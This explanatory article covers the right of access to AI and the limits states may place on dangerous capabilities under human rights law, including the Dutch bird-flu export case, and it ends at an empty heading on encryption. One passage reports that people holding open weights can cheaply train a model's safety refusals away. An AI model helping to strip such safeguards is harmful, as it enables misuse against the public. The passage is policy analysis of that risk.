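# The right of access to AI and restrictions on dangerous capabilities

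## What does access to AI mean, and what is being restricted?

Access to artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability of people, organisations and countries to use AI systems, to run and alter them on their own machines, and to share in building them, profiting from them and making decisions about them. Access is very uneven. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Yet in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and the rest of the world held the other 10%. Some governments, scientists and campaigners argue that people and countries have a right to more access.

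The companies and states that control the most capable AI systems have started to hold some of them back because they fear the systems could help someone attack computer networks or make weapons. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic gave a model with unusually strong hacking abilities only to selected organisations. Tuhu Nugraha discusses this decision in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma*. The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips. Policy that aims to keep a dangerous technology from spreading to more actors is called nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear arms control.

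The argument between the two camps is hard to follow because "access" has several meanings. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with the phrase "democratising AI". Companies used it to mean wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, shared profits and shared governance, and these goals can conflict. For example, if the public gets a say in governing a system, it may choose to restrict the system's use.

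For example, a public hospital network in a lower-income country might want three kinds of access to AI: an assistant to help its nurses with triage and paperwork, a copy of a model on its own servers, and a tool that finds security flaws in its patient-record software.

### Models, weights and compute

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large amount of data. During training, the developer's computers run text, images or other material through the program and adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs are good. The weights store what the model has learned, so anyone who has them and enough hardware effectively has the model. Everyone else can use it only if someone who has the weights gives them access.

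A model has open weights when its developer lets anyone download and run them. People often call such models "open source", but that term properly implies more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama models as an example. Their weights are available, but their training code is not, and the licence restricts what users may do.

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Training takes a great deal of it, which is one reason that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a model takes more compute each time a user asks it a question, so a model that is free to download can still be expensive to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that even a compressed version of one large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, needed eight top-end Nvidia chips, which cost about $200,000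 before servers and electricity. Some much smaller models, trained to imitate a larger one, ran on a personal computer.

### Six things people ask for

The table sets out what a supplier can still control after granting each request. The entries describe the usual case.

| Request | Can the supplier take it back? | Can the supplier see how people use it? | Can the supplier confine it to some uses? | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
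|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a website or programming interface | Yes, at once | Yes | Yes, imperfectly | Somewhat, since users share chips |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | Only on paper, by licence | No |
| Compute | Cloud time, yes; delivered chips, hardly | Cloud time, in part | Cloud time, in part | Yes |
| Knowledge of how to build models | No | No | No | The knowledge, no; experts' time, yes |
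| A share of the income | Future payments only | Through audits | In part, by earmarking | Yes |
| A say in decisions | Easily if a company granted it, less so if a treaty did | Does not arise | Yes, by setting its remit | Each new voice dilutes the rest |

A person can use a model by typing into a web page, or a hospital's own software can send it requests through a programming interface (API). Either way, the model's weights stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. Access is called managed when the developer admits only approved users or approved uses. A developer can also exclude whole countries. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list seven countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in January 2025, including China, Iran and Venezuela. Price excludes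 people too. They estimate that moderate monthly use of a leading model through its API cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly output per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia, although prices were falling fast.

Developers give up nearly all of that control when they release a model's weights. The United Nations panel rates the developer's ability to curb misuse of an open-weight model as "almost none". It rates that ability highest for closed models, but still considers it insufficient. Websites that host model files can delete them, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a large Llama model for less than $200 of computing. On the other hand, copying a file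 leaves no one else with less, so weights are among the cheapest things on the list to share widely.

Compute, by contrast, is scarce, and a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another. A supplier's control over compute depends on how it is provided. A supplier of cloud computing (time on someone else's machines, over the internet) can increase, reduce or end a customer's access. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it could also classify customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. A supplier has much less control over chips in a recipient's own data centre, which is one reason why a government that wants independence would prefer them.

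Knowledge of how to build models is partly written down in papers and code, and partly in engineers' heads. Nobody can take it back once it has spread, but a country can lose it when its engineers leave. Reportedly, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still working there in 2022. The knowledge is also of limited use alone, since a trained engineer cannot build much without chips or data.

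Money is the most flexible thing to share and the least directly dangerous, because cash doesn't itself provide a dangerous capability, though the recipient could use it to buy compute. But it is hard to persuade donors to pay. Only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations' foreign-aid target in 2023.

A say in decisions about AI can be quite modest. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) treats two company experiments in public consultation, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as first steps. The gap in participation is wider between states, with 118 countries, most of them in the global South, taking no part in the major discussions on AI governance. When the UN panel published its report, Secretary-General António Guterres warned that governments and people will have less say the longer AI advances without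 shared rules (UN News, 2026). Including more states in these decisions does not give them dangerous capabilities, but states with a lead in AI may still resist it because the newcomers could vote to loosen or tighten restrictions.

### Dangerous capabilities and dual use

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, for example by cyberattack or with a biological weapon. This definition excludes repeating what any textbook contains, which gives no material help, and writing a convincing scam email, which does harm on a smaller scale.

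There is evidence that models have such abilities, or are close enough to worry their developers. In one competition described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The biological evidence is weaker than the cyber evidence, because failing to rule out a capability is far from observing it and the obstacles to obtaining materials remain hard to assess.

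Most of these abilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. Finding software flaws is the clearest example. The person looking reads the code, spots a place where the program trusts input that it should check, writes an input that exploits the mistake, and runs it to confirm. Defenders and attackers do identical work up to this point. Then the defender repairs the code, while the attacker breaks in. A developer cannot easily train a model to be good at defense and bad at attack, since nearly all the skill lies in the steps they share. Which side gains more from AI overall is still uncertain.

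Beneficial and harmful uses overlap in biology too. Seger and colleagues point out that an AI drug-discovery tool can also search for new toxins, and that few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it themselves. A restricted group could run the tool while everyone received the medicines. That solution looks good for drug discovery but worse for finding software flaws, because every organisation that runs software has to defend it.

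### Who is asking

A hospital's patients, the country's government and a local start-up that wants to sell software to the hospital could all demand access to AI, but each would be making a different claim.

A patient seeking access to AI would invoke a human right, perhaps the right to health or the right to science, which is the right to take part in scientific progress and enjoy its benefits. The patient needs a correct diagnosis, and a doctor with a restricted system may be able to provide it. The patient's claim can therefore be strong without extending to the model's weights. A scientist who invokes the right to science in order to take part in research has more reason to ask for the weights.

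Governments discuss access to AI in terms of development and equality between states. Dennis and colleagues distinguish economic growth from technological self-determination, two aims that are often grouped together. They define self-determination as a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs. Rented access to foreign models may well deliver growth, but a service that somebody abroad can switch off is a poor foundation for self-determination. In The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), Zenobia Chan argues that what matters to most users in her region is price, performance in local languages, the cost of changing suppliers, and whether foreign security policy will delay or reduce what they receive. Nugraha objects in Modern Diplomacy that countries outside the circle of early users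 get less time to prepare for a powerful model and no part in deciding what counts as a risk.

Researchers and firms mostly appeal to the freedom to publish what they have made and to use what others have published. Researchers also have a scientific interest in open weights, since they cannot fully examine a model without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists harm to open science and concentration of power among the possible costs of keeping some models closed. Among firms, principle is difficult to separate from commercial interest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places Nvidia, Meta and the model-hosting company Hugging Face on the side of open weights, and Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run downloaded models, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access by subscription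 and by the request. The division is not strict, as OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025.

### Three requests from one hospital

The nurses' assistant raises hardly any conflict with nonproliferation. A hosted model can do the job, its developer can watch for abuse, and questions about fevers and doses have little to do with weapons. The network's infectious-disease laboratory may sometimes be blocked by filters intended for other users. The safety problem is bad medical advice, which may be worse here than in a rich country because models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data. Good results also depend on the hospital's ability to provide follow-up care. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the United Nations panel credits the benefit partly to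 an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment afterwards. The main obstacles to this request are money, language and follow-up care.

The local copy is a harder case. The network wants patient records to stay in the building, and it wants a service that still works when the internet connection fails or a foreign company changes its terms. Solaiman and colleagues list privacy, a stable version and independence from outsiders as advantages of running a model locally, but note that nobody can monitor what a local user does. The advantages and the drawback both arise because the developer does not control a local copy, so it cannot cut off any user, whether a hospital or a criminal.

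How much this matters depends on which model the hospital needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, and writing triage notes probably doesn't require a frontier model. There is little to dispute if an older or smaller open model without dangerous capabilities is good enough. If the hospital needs a model with dangerous capabilities, the developer could deliver the weights to the hospital alone, but the hospital would then have to keep them secure. Meta tried to limit the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and they leaked onto a public file-sharing network within about a week.

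The conflict is direct for the flaw-finding tool because the requested capability is the dangerous one. A supplier cannot tell a defender's list of flaws from an attacker's by looking only at the output, so it has to ask who the user is and whose software is being examined. Giving access even to the hospital, which seems an ideal applicant, is risky because other hospitals may well run the same record software, and a list of its weaknesses could show attackers how to break into their systems. Refusing access is also risky because the flaws remain, and attackers with comparable tools can look for them without approval.

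The hospital could get the benefit without the tool, much as a restricted drug-discovery system can still supply medicines to everyone. The supplier, or a national cybersecurity agency with access to the model, could examine the software and send back the repairs. But the hospital would have to show its code to outsiders and wait its turn. It would also need staff to install the repairs on every machine, which may be the harder part for a network with two or three technicians.

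## Does any law give people a right to AI?

No global treaty explicitly includes a right to AI. The closest thing in international law is the right to science, which the hospital network's patients, its researchers and its government could each try to invoke. This right is old but was obscure for most of its history. Yu (2025) suggests in *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science* that no other right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has been interpreted so little.

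### The wording and the arguments behind it

Article 27 of the Universal Declaration, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". The Declaration is not a treaty, though many lawyers now regard it as custom that binds every state. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 (the Covenant) is a treaty. In Article 15, states recognise everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". They also promise to take steps to develop and spread science and to respect the freedom that research needs.

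Both articles also give people who produce scientific, literary or artistic work a right to protection of their "moral and material interests" in it. This gives an AI developer only a weak argument that human rights law protects its model as much as it protects the public's access. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, repeats in *General comment No. 25* (2020) its view that this right of human creators differs from most entitlements in intellectual property law. A company that owns model weights usually relies on those entitlements. The novelists and scientists whose writing went into the training data may have a better claim under these articles than the company does.

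Mikel Mancisidor, who steered the drafting of General Comment 25, reconstructs the long argument over the wording of Article 27 in *The Dawning of a Right*, from a collection edited by Porsdam and Porsdam Mann (2021). The first draft, by the Canadian jurist John Humphrey, had a right "to share in the benefits of science". The delegates adopted a Chinese proposal that widened this to sharing in scientific advancement itself but dropped the word "benefits". Cuba's delegate wanted it back, arguing that not everyone is gifted enough to contribute to science. The delegates then added the benefits to the Chinese text, so the article covers both taking part in science and benefiting from it. Mancisidor thinks English readers tend to miss the first, because "share in" sounds passive, while the equally valid French and Spanish texts use the ordinary verb for "participate".

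The delegates also argued about what science is for. Hiroshima was a recent memory, and the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors took place while they were drafting. The Soviet Union proposed a clause requiring science to serve progress, democracy and international peace. Eleanor Roosevelt, for the United States, feared that governments would use it as a pretext to control scientists, and the delegates voted down all three purposes.

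That vote matters for AI because it leaves a state little room to argue that research with criminal or military uses falls outside the right. The state therefore has to admit that it is limiting a right and justify the limit. The point isn't quite settled, since drafting history is only a secondary guide to what a text means, and the committee has since said that states should give priority to science that serves peace and human rights.

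### What General Comment 25 adds

Article 15 is so brief that governments had little idea what it required until the committee published General Comment 25 in April 2020. The committee's interpretation carries authority, but no state has signed it, and a government can dispute it more easily than it can dispute the Covenant.

The committee defines an application as the use of science to meet people's particular needs, and its examples include medical uses and information technology. Benefits are broader, and include scientific knowledge as well as products such as vaccines and instruments. The nurses' triage assistant is plainly an application, and a paper on how to train one is knowledge. A model's weights are harder to classify, because they could count as a product or as knowledge that comes directly from research. The committee, writing two years before ChatGPT was released, did not consider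 them. The classification matters because the committee wants products to be affordable to those who need them and knowledge to circulate broadly.

Availability, the first element of the right, means that science is advancing and its results are spreading. The committee tells states to promote open science and to let the public see the findings and data they fund. That helps anyone who wants the weights of a model trained with government money, but it helps much less when a company paid for the training, and companies built most of the leading models.

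Accessibility means that people can reach the applications of science without discrimination, particularly those they need to enjoy other rights. They should also be able to learn about the risks and take part in research. The committee also asks for quality, meaning the most advanced science that experts generally accept and can verify. A lower-income country could cite this if richer states offered it only outdated models. But a newly released model is hardly "generally accepted", and the committee counts regulation and certification as part of quality.

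As with other rights in the Covenant, a government has to respect, protect and fulfil this one. To respect it, the government must not itself obstruct people, as it would by censoring the internet or by keeping its scientists from working with foreign colleagues without good reason. To protect it, the government must stop others, such as laboratories, from withholding knowledge or discriminating. To fulfil it, the government must spend money and pass laws so that people get the benefits. In the hospital's case, the health ministry respects the right by not banning the nurses' assistant without good reason, and fulfilling the right requires someone to pay for the assistant.

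The main difficulty is paying for access, and the Covenant lets states provide it gradually, to the maximum of their available resources. A poor country does not break the treaty merely because its clinics have no AI. But the state must start taking steps within a reasonably short time, and it must end discrimination immediately. The committee also presumes that states may not take backward steps, such as changing the law in a way that reduces international scientific collaboration. Lawyers could use that presumption to challenge a new law that took away open models people were already using, although the state could still try to show that the law was necessary and proportionate.

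The committee also sets minimum duties, which it calls core obligations. One of them is to ensure access to "those applications of scientific progress that are critical" to health and to other economic and social rights. A state that falls short must show that it has made every reasonable effort, including by seeking help from abroad. This is the best legal basis for a claim to AI, but the claim depends almost entirely on whether the application counts as "critical". A system that screens for diabetic eye disease in a district without an eye specialist probably qualifies, while software that saves a nurse twenty minutes of paperwork probably doesn't, unless the ward is so short of staff that some patients would otherwise not be seen.

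The committee accepts that patents encourage research, but it also blames intellectual property for directing money towards profitable problems, restricting the flow of information and raising prices. States therefore have a duty to prevent unreasonable prices from denying large parts of the population essential medicines, seeds and schoolbooks. The committee does not include AI in that list. For medicines, states should use the exceptions in trade law where necessary, such as compulsory licences, which let a manufacturer copy a patented drug without the owner's consent. The analogy between patented drugs and AI is imperfect anyway. An inventor has to publish an invention to patent it, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, so permission to copy them is no use to someone who doesn't have them.

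The committee says little about access to AI, and nothing it says about AI obliges a state to give anyone a model. It expects large gains in productivity from AI and asks states to expand the benefits while reducing the risks. Its specific requests concern global regulation, discrimination by algorithms, explanations for automated decisions, retraining for people who lose their jobs, and control over data. It also names autonomous weapons among the dangers that countries can only deal with together.

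### Who would have to provide it

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The UN refugee agency's table *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* listed China, India, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Israel as parties in July 2024. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and the United States were not parties. The United States, which has the most AI computing power and is home to OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Covenant in 1977 but has never ratified it, so it has not accepted the Covenant's duties. Article 27 of the Declaration is unlikely to bind it as customary law either, because the article is vague and rarely used, and it is far from clear that every article of the Declaration has become custom.

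Patients in a country that has joined have their first claim against their own government. Any claim against richer states is doubtful. The committee writes that developed countries should help developing ones build up their science, and that states should share the benefits, especially those that bear on other rights. *International cooperation under the human right to science* (Achermann and Besson, 2023) points out that the committee consistently uses the word "should" here. The committee discusses obligations abroad only in two closing paragraphs, which deal mainly with international agreements, intellectual property and multinational companies. The paper also criticises the committee for never working out which state owes what to whom.

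Achermann and Besson propose separating duties from responsibilities. A state owes duties to the people under its effective control, wherever they are. Towards everyone else, it has a responsibility to support the state that does owe them duties, and it owes this support to the Covenant's other members, not to the people concerned. On this view, a patient in Ethiopia has a right against Ethiopia, and France ought to help Ethiopia honour it, but the patient cannot demand anything from France. Achermann and Besson would like the burden to be shared fairly through international institutions, which do not yet exist.

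Companies don't sign human rights treaties, so the committee reaches them only through states. States must require the multinationals they control to check that their business respects the right, at home and abroad. France could owe such a duty in respect of the developer Mistral, and China in respect of DeepSeek. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the state best placed to act is the United States, which hasn't joined the treaty. It is also a stretch to read a duty not to harm people's rights as a duty to supply everybody who needs the product.

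Enforcement is weak too. The committee insists that courts can enforce the right. But people can complain to the committee itself only if their state has joined an additional treaty, the Optional Protocol, and only after they have tried every legal option in their own country. Thirty states had joined by November 2024. The United Kingdom has not, as Human Rights Tracker's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR)* notes. Tribunals and committees have made little use of the right, according to *Implementing the human right to science in the context of health* (2024), so it is hard to predict what a court would order. A court can lift a ban fairly easily, but judges tend to leave budget decisions, such as buying ten thousand software licences, to governments.

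### Stretching the right to cover AI

Yu applies General Comment 25 to generative AI and concludes that the right to science does more to constrain AI than to enable it, although it does some of both. He finds some support for more AI in the principle that people should share in its benefits. But the right's drafters were reacting to the abuse of science in the Second World War, and the committee has kept some of their wariness. It permits limits on science, advises precaution where serious harm is possible but uncertain, and wants states to regulate technology companies. Yu's list of constraints is fair, but many of them concern how a developer builds and runs a system, and people can support those constraints while still wanting access to it. For example, a hospital may want a triage assistant and also insist that it not discriminate.

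Yu argues that both sides in the dispute over Covid vaccine patents could appeal to the right, one on behalf of today's patients and the other on behalf of future inventions. This is awkward for campaigners because AI developers can make the second argument too. Income from closed models helps pay for the next ones.

Achermann and Besson put more weight on taking part. They treat science as a public good that people produce together, so the right covers doing science, helping to organise it, receiving its products and being safe from its harms. Farida Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on cultural rights, had already told the UN Human Rights Council in 2012 that the right includes taking part in decisions. A right to take part is a good basis for giving the public a say in how AI develops, and a fairly good one for a researcher who asks to study a closed model. But it has never meant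 a right to use every scientific instrument. Astronomers compete for hours on a large telescope, and nobody thinks that a fair selection breaches the human rights of those who lose.

A government that wants chips and data centres may do better to invoke the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986 and which belongs to peoples as well as individuals. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, apply this right to AI because they fear it will widen existing economic and digital divides. They cite the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a treaty that holds all states responsible but allows for their different means. They acknowledge that the right to development is more contested among states than cultural rights are. The 1986 declaration is not a treaty. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights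 is a treaty that includes the right, but it binds only African states, which own very few of the world's advanced chips.

Some lawyers would rather nobody proclaimed a right to AI. Philip Alston warned in 1984 that UN bodies were announcing new rights so freely that they risked devaluing the old ones, and Yu repeats the warning. It has some force here, because a government that holds political prisoners could cite subsidised chatbots as evidence that it respects human rights. Yu also cites Mary Ann Glendon's complaint that arguing in terms of rights makes compromise harder, and decisions about dangerous models will require a lot of compromise.

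Campaigners can avoid most of Alston's objection by arguing that AI is an application of science like any other, instead of claiming a new right. But then their claim is only as strong as the need behind it. For example, if a cheaper tool or an extra nurse would serve patients equally well, the patients' right to health doesn't entitle them to AI in particular.

### Montana's right to compute

In the US state of Montana, the Right to Compute Act of 2025 protects people's freedom to own computing resources privately and use them for lawful purposes. The state government may restrict that freedom only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary, and narrowly tailored, to serve a compelling interest in public health or safety. The Act is based on the rights to property and free expression, not on a right to share in the benefits of science. Legislators in New Hampshire have proposed similar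 protection.

Montana's Act gives a resident who downloads an open model and runs it at home a defence against state officials. It doesn't help a resident who can't afford the chips, or a hospital that a developer has turned away, because it restrains only government. It also doesn't restrain the federal government, which controls chip exports. In the committee's terms, Montana has accepted a duty to respect but not the duties to protect and fulfil.

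### Benefits, models and weights

If the hospital network's country has joined the Covenant, its patients have a respectable legal claim against their own government to some of the benefits of AI. The claim is strong where an application is critical to their health and the country can afford it. They cannot easily turn this into a claim to a particular model, because the committee leaves states wide discretion over means, and the ministry may choose a cheaper model or none. A patient could argue for a specific model only if it did something vital that nothing else could. That might be true of the flaw-finding tool during a wave of attacks on hospitals, but even then the patients need the repaired software, which someone else could supply.

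The claim to weights is weaker still, because neither the two articles nor General Comment 25 requires an unwilling company to hand them over. A researcher whose government forbids her to release a model has a more direct legal argument than a hospital that wants to download it. According to the committee, scientists have in principle a right to publish their results, and a state that restricts this right must meet the Article 4 test, the Covenant's conditions for limiting a right. States should also ensure that any contract stopping researchers from publishing is reasonable and consistent with the public interest.

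## When may a state limit the right to science because knowledge is dangerous?

A government that has joined the Covenant must satisfy Article 4 to stop a researcher from releasing a model or a paper. Article 4 allows limits on the Covenant's rights only if they are set by law, are compatible with the nature of those rights, and are imposed "solely for the purpose of promoting the general welfare in a democratic society". The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights turned these conditions into a working test in General Comment 25.

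### The Article 4 test

The government has to answer five questions:

1. Does a law provide for the restriction?
2. Does the restriction promote the general welfare?
3. Does it respect the core obligations, the minimum that every state owes?
4. Could a less restrictive measure reasonably achieve the same aim? If so, the government must choose that one.
5. Do the benefits at least match the burden on people's enjoyment of the right?

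Article 4 requires restrictions to be set by law, so a ministry can't impose one through an informal request. Restrictions must also promote the general welfare. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict speech to protect national security, but Article 4 doesn't mention national security, so a government has to argue that people in general would be worse off without the restriction. That is easy to argue about instructions for causing a pandemic, but harder to argue about an encryption flaw that a government hides because its own spies are using it.

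Several of the core obligations refer back to Article 4. States must, for instance, remove limits on research that are incompatible with Article 4 and repeal laws that "unjustifiably" restrict access to scientific information. A restriction on research that passes the rest of the test therefore meets these obligations too, so they add little here. The core obligations matter more when a restriction cuts people off from an application that is critical to their health. If rural clinics came to depend on an open triage model, a ban on it could fail the test for that reason alone, however well it prevented misuse.

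Most disputes about dangerous knowledge will be about whether a less restrictive measure would be enough, because a government nearly always has options short of a ban. It could delay publication, require some details to be removed, or limit who can read the work. But the committee compares only measures that are reasonably capable of achieving the aim, and a government can argue that these options don't work because information can't be taken back once it is released.

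The committee is most suspicious of limits on what research may contain. It accepts rules that make products safe or protect research participants, but it places "a strict burden of justification" on the state for any limit on content, so the researcher doesn't have to prove that her paper is harmless. A rule that medical chatbots must pass a safety test is ordinary product regulation, while a ban on explaining how a developer trained a model needs a much stronger justification. An order not to release weights could count as either product regulation or a limit on content.

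A state can overcome the presumption against backward steps only in exceptional circumstances. The measure must be necessary and proportionate, last only as long as it is needed, and not fall disproportionately on disadvantaged groups. A law against open models already in circulation would probably need an expiry date or regular reviews, and some provision for users such as the hospital network.

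### Precaution and anticipation

A strict burden of justification is hard to meet when a government fears a disaster that has never happened. The usual answer is the precautionary principle, which the committee endorses. Under this principle, when an action may lead to unacceptable harm, the state should act to avoid or reduce that harm even without full scientific certainty. Harm is unacceptable if, among other things, it threatens human life or health, as a pandemic or a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals clearly would.

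However, the committee applies precaution broadly only to the use of scientific results. Freedom of research can be limited only under Article 4, and the committee adds that precaution should not prevent scientific progress. A plausible but unproven danger may therefore justify holding back a product but not suppressing a paper. The committee also wants governments to publish the risks in controversial cases so that society can decide whether to accept them. This is difficult when the details themselves are dangerous, but a government can usually disclose that a danger exists, and roughly how serious it is, without revealing how to cause it.

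Samantha Besson argues that the right to science includes a duty to anticipate harm. If she is correct, a state that ignores foreseeable misuse of AI fails to honour that right, and the right is the legal basis for both access and restrictions. *Look before you leap* (2024), an article in a journal issue on this idea, is more cautious. It treats the duty to prevent harm from science as well established but finds it unclear whether existing international law covers harms that are still only potential. It notes that anticipation is not a legal concept and that lawyers would have to build one from the duty to prevent harm, precaution and due diligence.

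A government could abuse such a duty by claiming that almost any research might lead to a future catastrophe. The article's partial answer is that precaution and due diligence already include tests of necessity and proportionality. A state acting on a forecast would still have to justify what it did. It could also meet much of the duty without restricting research, for example by paying for tests of new models or helping hospitals fix their software.

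### Three cases about embryos

There is very little international case law on this question. The three decisions that lawyers cite most often are about fertility treatment and embryos, and none involved research that a state suppressed because somebody might misuse it.

The decision most favourable to the right to science is *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights issued in 2012. Costa Rica had in effect banned in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 2000, when its constitutional court struck down the rules permitting it on the ground that the technique endangered embryos. Several infertile couples complained, and the Inter-American Court found that Costa Rica had violated their rights to personal integrity, personal liberty, private life and family under the American Convention on Human Rights. It invoked the right to science in support of those rights, reasoning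 that reproductive freedom includes access to the medical technology needed to exercise it and that states may not restrict this access disproportionately. The ban failed because it severely harmed the couples and gave embryos only slight protection.

The European Court of Human Rights was much more deferential in *Parrillo v. Italy* (2015). Adelina Parrillo and her partner had created five embryos through IVF before he died. She wanted to donate them to stem-cell research, but a 2004 Italian law prohibited experiments on embryos. The European Convention contains no right to science. The court considered the ban under Article 8, which protects private life, and upheld it by sixteen votes to one. The judges noted that European states disagreed about embryo research, and gave Italy wide discretion to weigh the interests of science against its moral objections.

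*S.C. and G.P. v. Italy* (2019) went to the UN committee itself and concerned the same Italian law. A couple had IVF, and tests found one embryo without the hereditary bone disorder they wanted to avoid. The embryo was unlikely to implant, so the woman asked not to have it transferred. The clinic told her she could no longer withdraw her consent, and she went through with the transfer and later miscarried. The committee found that Italy had violated her right to health under Article 12, both alone and in combination with women's right to equal treatment. The couple also complained under Article 15 that they could not donate their other embryos to research. The committee declared that complaint inadmissible because they had not sufficiently substantiated it, so it did not decide whether Italy could justify the ban.

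A hospital denied a useful AI tool could rely partly on the Costa Rican case, because it too would be asking for a technology that people need to exercise another right. The three cases offer little support to a researcher who wants to publish dangerous findings. *Parrillo* suggests that a court will hesitate to overrule a government where countries disagree, as they do about AI.

### Did flu researchers need an export licence?

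Two Dutch courts came closer to addressing dangerous knowledge. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. He hoped the findings would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature and test vaccines before a pandemic began. Critics feared that publishing the full details would help terrorists, or lead less careful laboratories to repeat the work and have an accident.

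The US-based journal *Science* was considering the paper. A US biosecurity advisory board first recommended leaving out some of the methods, but in March 2012 it supported publishing a revised version, though a third of its members were still opposed. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority over publication.

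The Dutch government was stricter and treated the manuscript as an export. European Union rules on dual-use goods cover technical information as well as equipment, and this virus was on the list. According to *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017), no European government had previously required an export permit for submitting a manuscript to a journal. Breaking the rules could bring six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier gave in and applied for a permit, which he received on 27 April 2012. In a letter to parliament that day, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture and Innovation, 2012), the state secretary mentioned the American board's favourable advice as a consideration.

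The medical centre then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a permit. His lawyer relied on the exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain, but the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments in September 2013. It reasoned that the paper went beyond known methods, that producing an airborne virus was a practical goal, and that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need permits from then on. But in mid-2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the law required a permit. It held that the Haarlem court should not have heard the case, because Fouchier had applied for a permit and received it, which left him nothing to sue over.

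Neither court could have applied the committee's version of the Article 4 test, because General Comment 25 did not exist yet. In hindsight, the test gives a mixed result. The government could point to a law and a very good aim, but it is less clear whether scientists could have known that the law covered them. In Arms Control Law's interview *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on a Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity, thought that an article in a Dutch journal might formally need no permit, even though anyone abroad could read it within minutes. He also found it a little ridiculous to get a permit for a conference talk. Fouchier had already presented his first results at a conference in Malta.

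The Haarlem court also nearly reversed the burden of justification. It treated nonproliferation as the priority and read the exemptions narrowly, so the researchers had to show that one applied. The committee would first require the state to show why it needed to control the content of a paper at all.

The government had difficulty using a less restrictive measure because European rules let it only allow full publication or refuse it. A redacted paper was one possible compromise, but the editors of *Science* and *Nature* objected that responsible flu researchers needed the details and no system existed for getting these to them. Redaction also carried a diplomatic risk. Poorer countries supply flu samples under a 2011 agreement because they expect to benefit from the research, and they might stop if richer countries kept the results to themselves. Enemark proposes a "targeted export" permit,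 under which the government would pay to send the full findings to named scientists with a real need for them. This is sensible and close to what AI developers call managed access. But findings sent to many people are likely to leak, as Meta's first LLaMA weights did, and restricting them to a few excludes people who could have helped.

Nobody could measure the benefits and risks with any confidence. Fouchier argued that publication added almost no danger because similar methods were already public. In discussions of AI, people now call this added danger marginal risk. Enemark replies that a paper also collects scattered information and explains it clearly, so a malicious reader needs less time and skill. The benefits were doubtful too. The chairman of the American board had little confidence that health officials could spot such a virus in nature in time to stop it, however much they knew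 about it.

Requiring a permit probably passes the test, since Fouchier only had to fill in a form and wait a few weeks at most. A refusal would have been much harder to defend unless the government could show why sending the paper to selected laboratories would not have been enough. Enemark also considers whether precaution should have led the government to refuse, and thinks not, partly because a pandemic eventually ends and so isn't irreversible. That reason is weak, because death is irreversible and a threat to human life is enough by itself under the committee's definition.

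The annulment left Dutch scientists with little guidance. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that most people assumed they still needed a permit, and that anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying for one. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had suggested a permanent, independent commission to advise researchers, but the government preferred to rely on its own offices. A decade later, Héau (2025) found that European countries still had trouble applying export controls to universities.

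### Encryption code as speech

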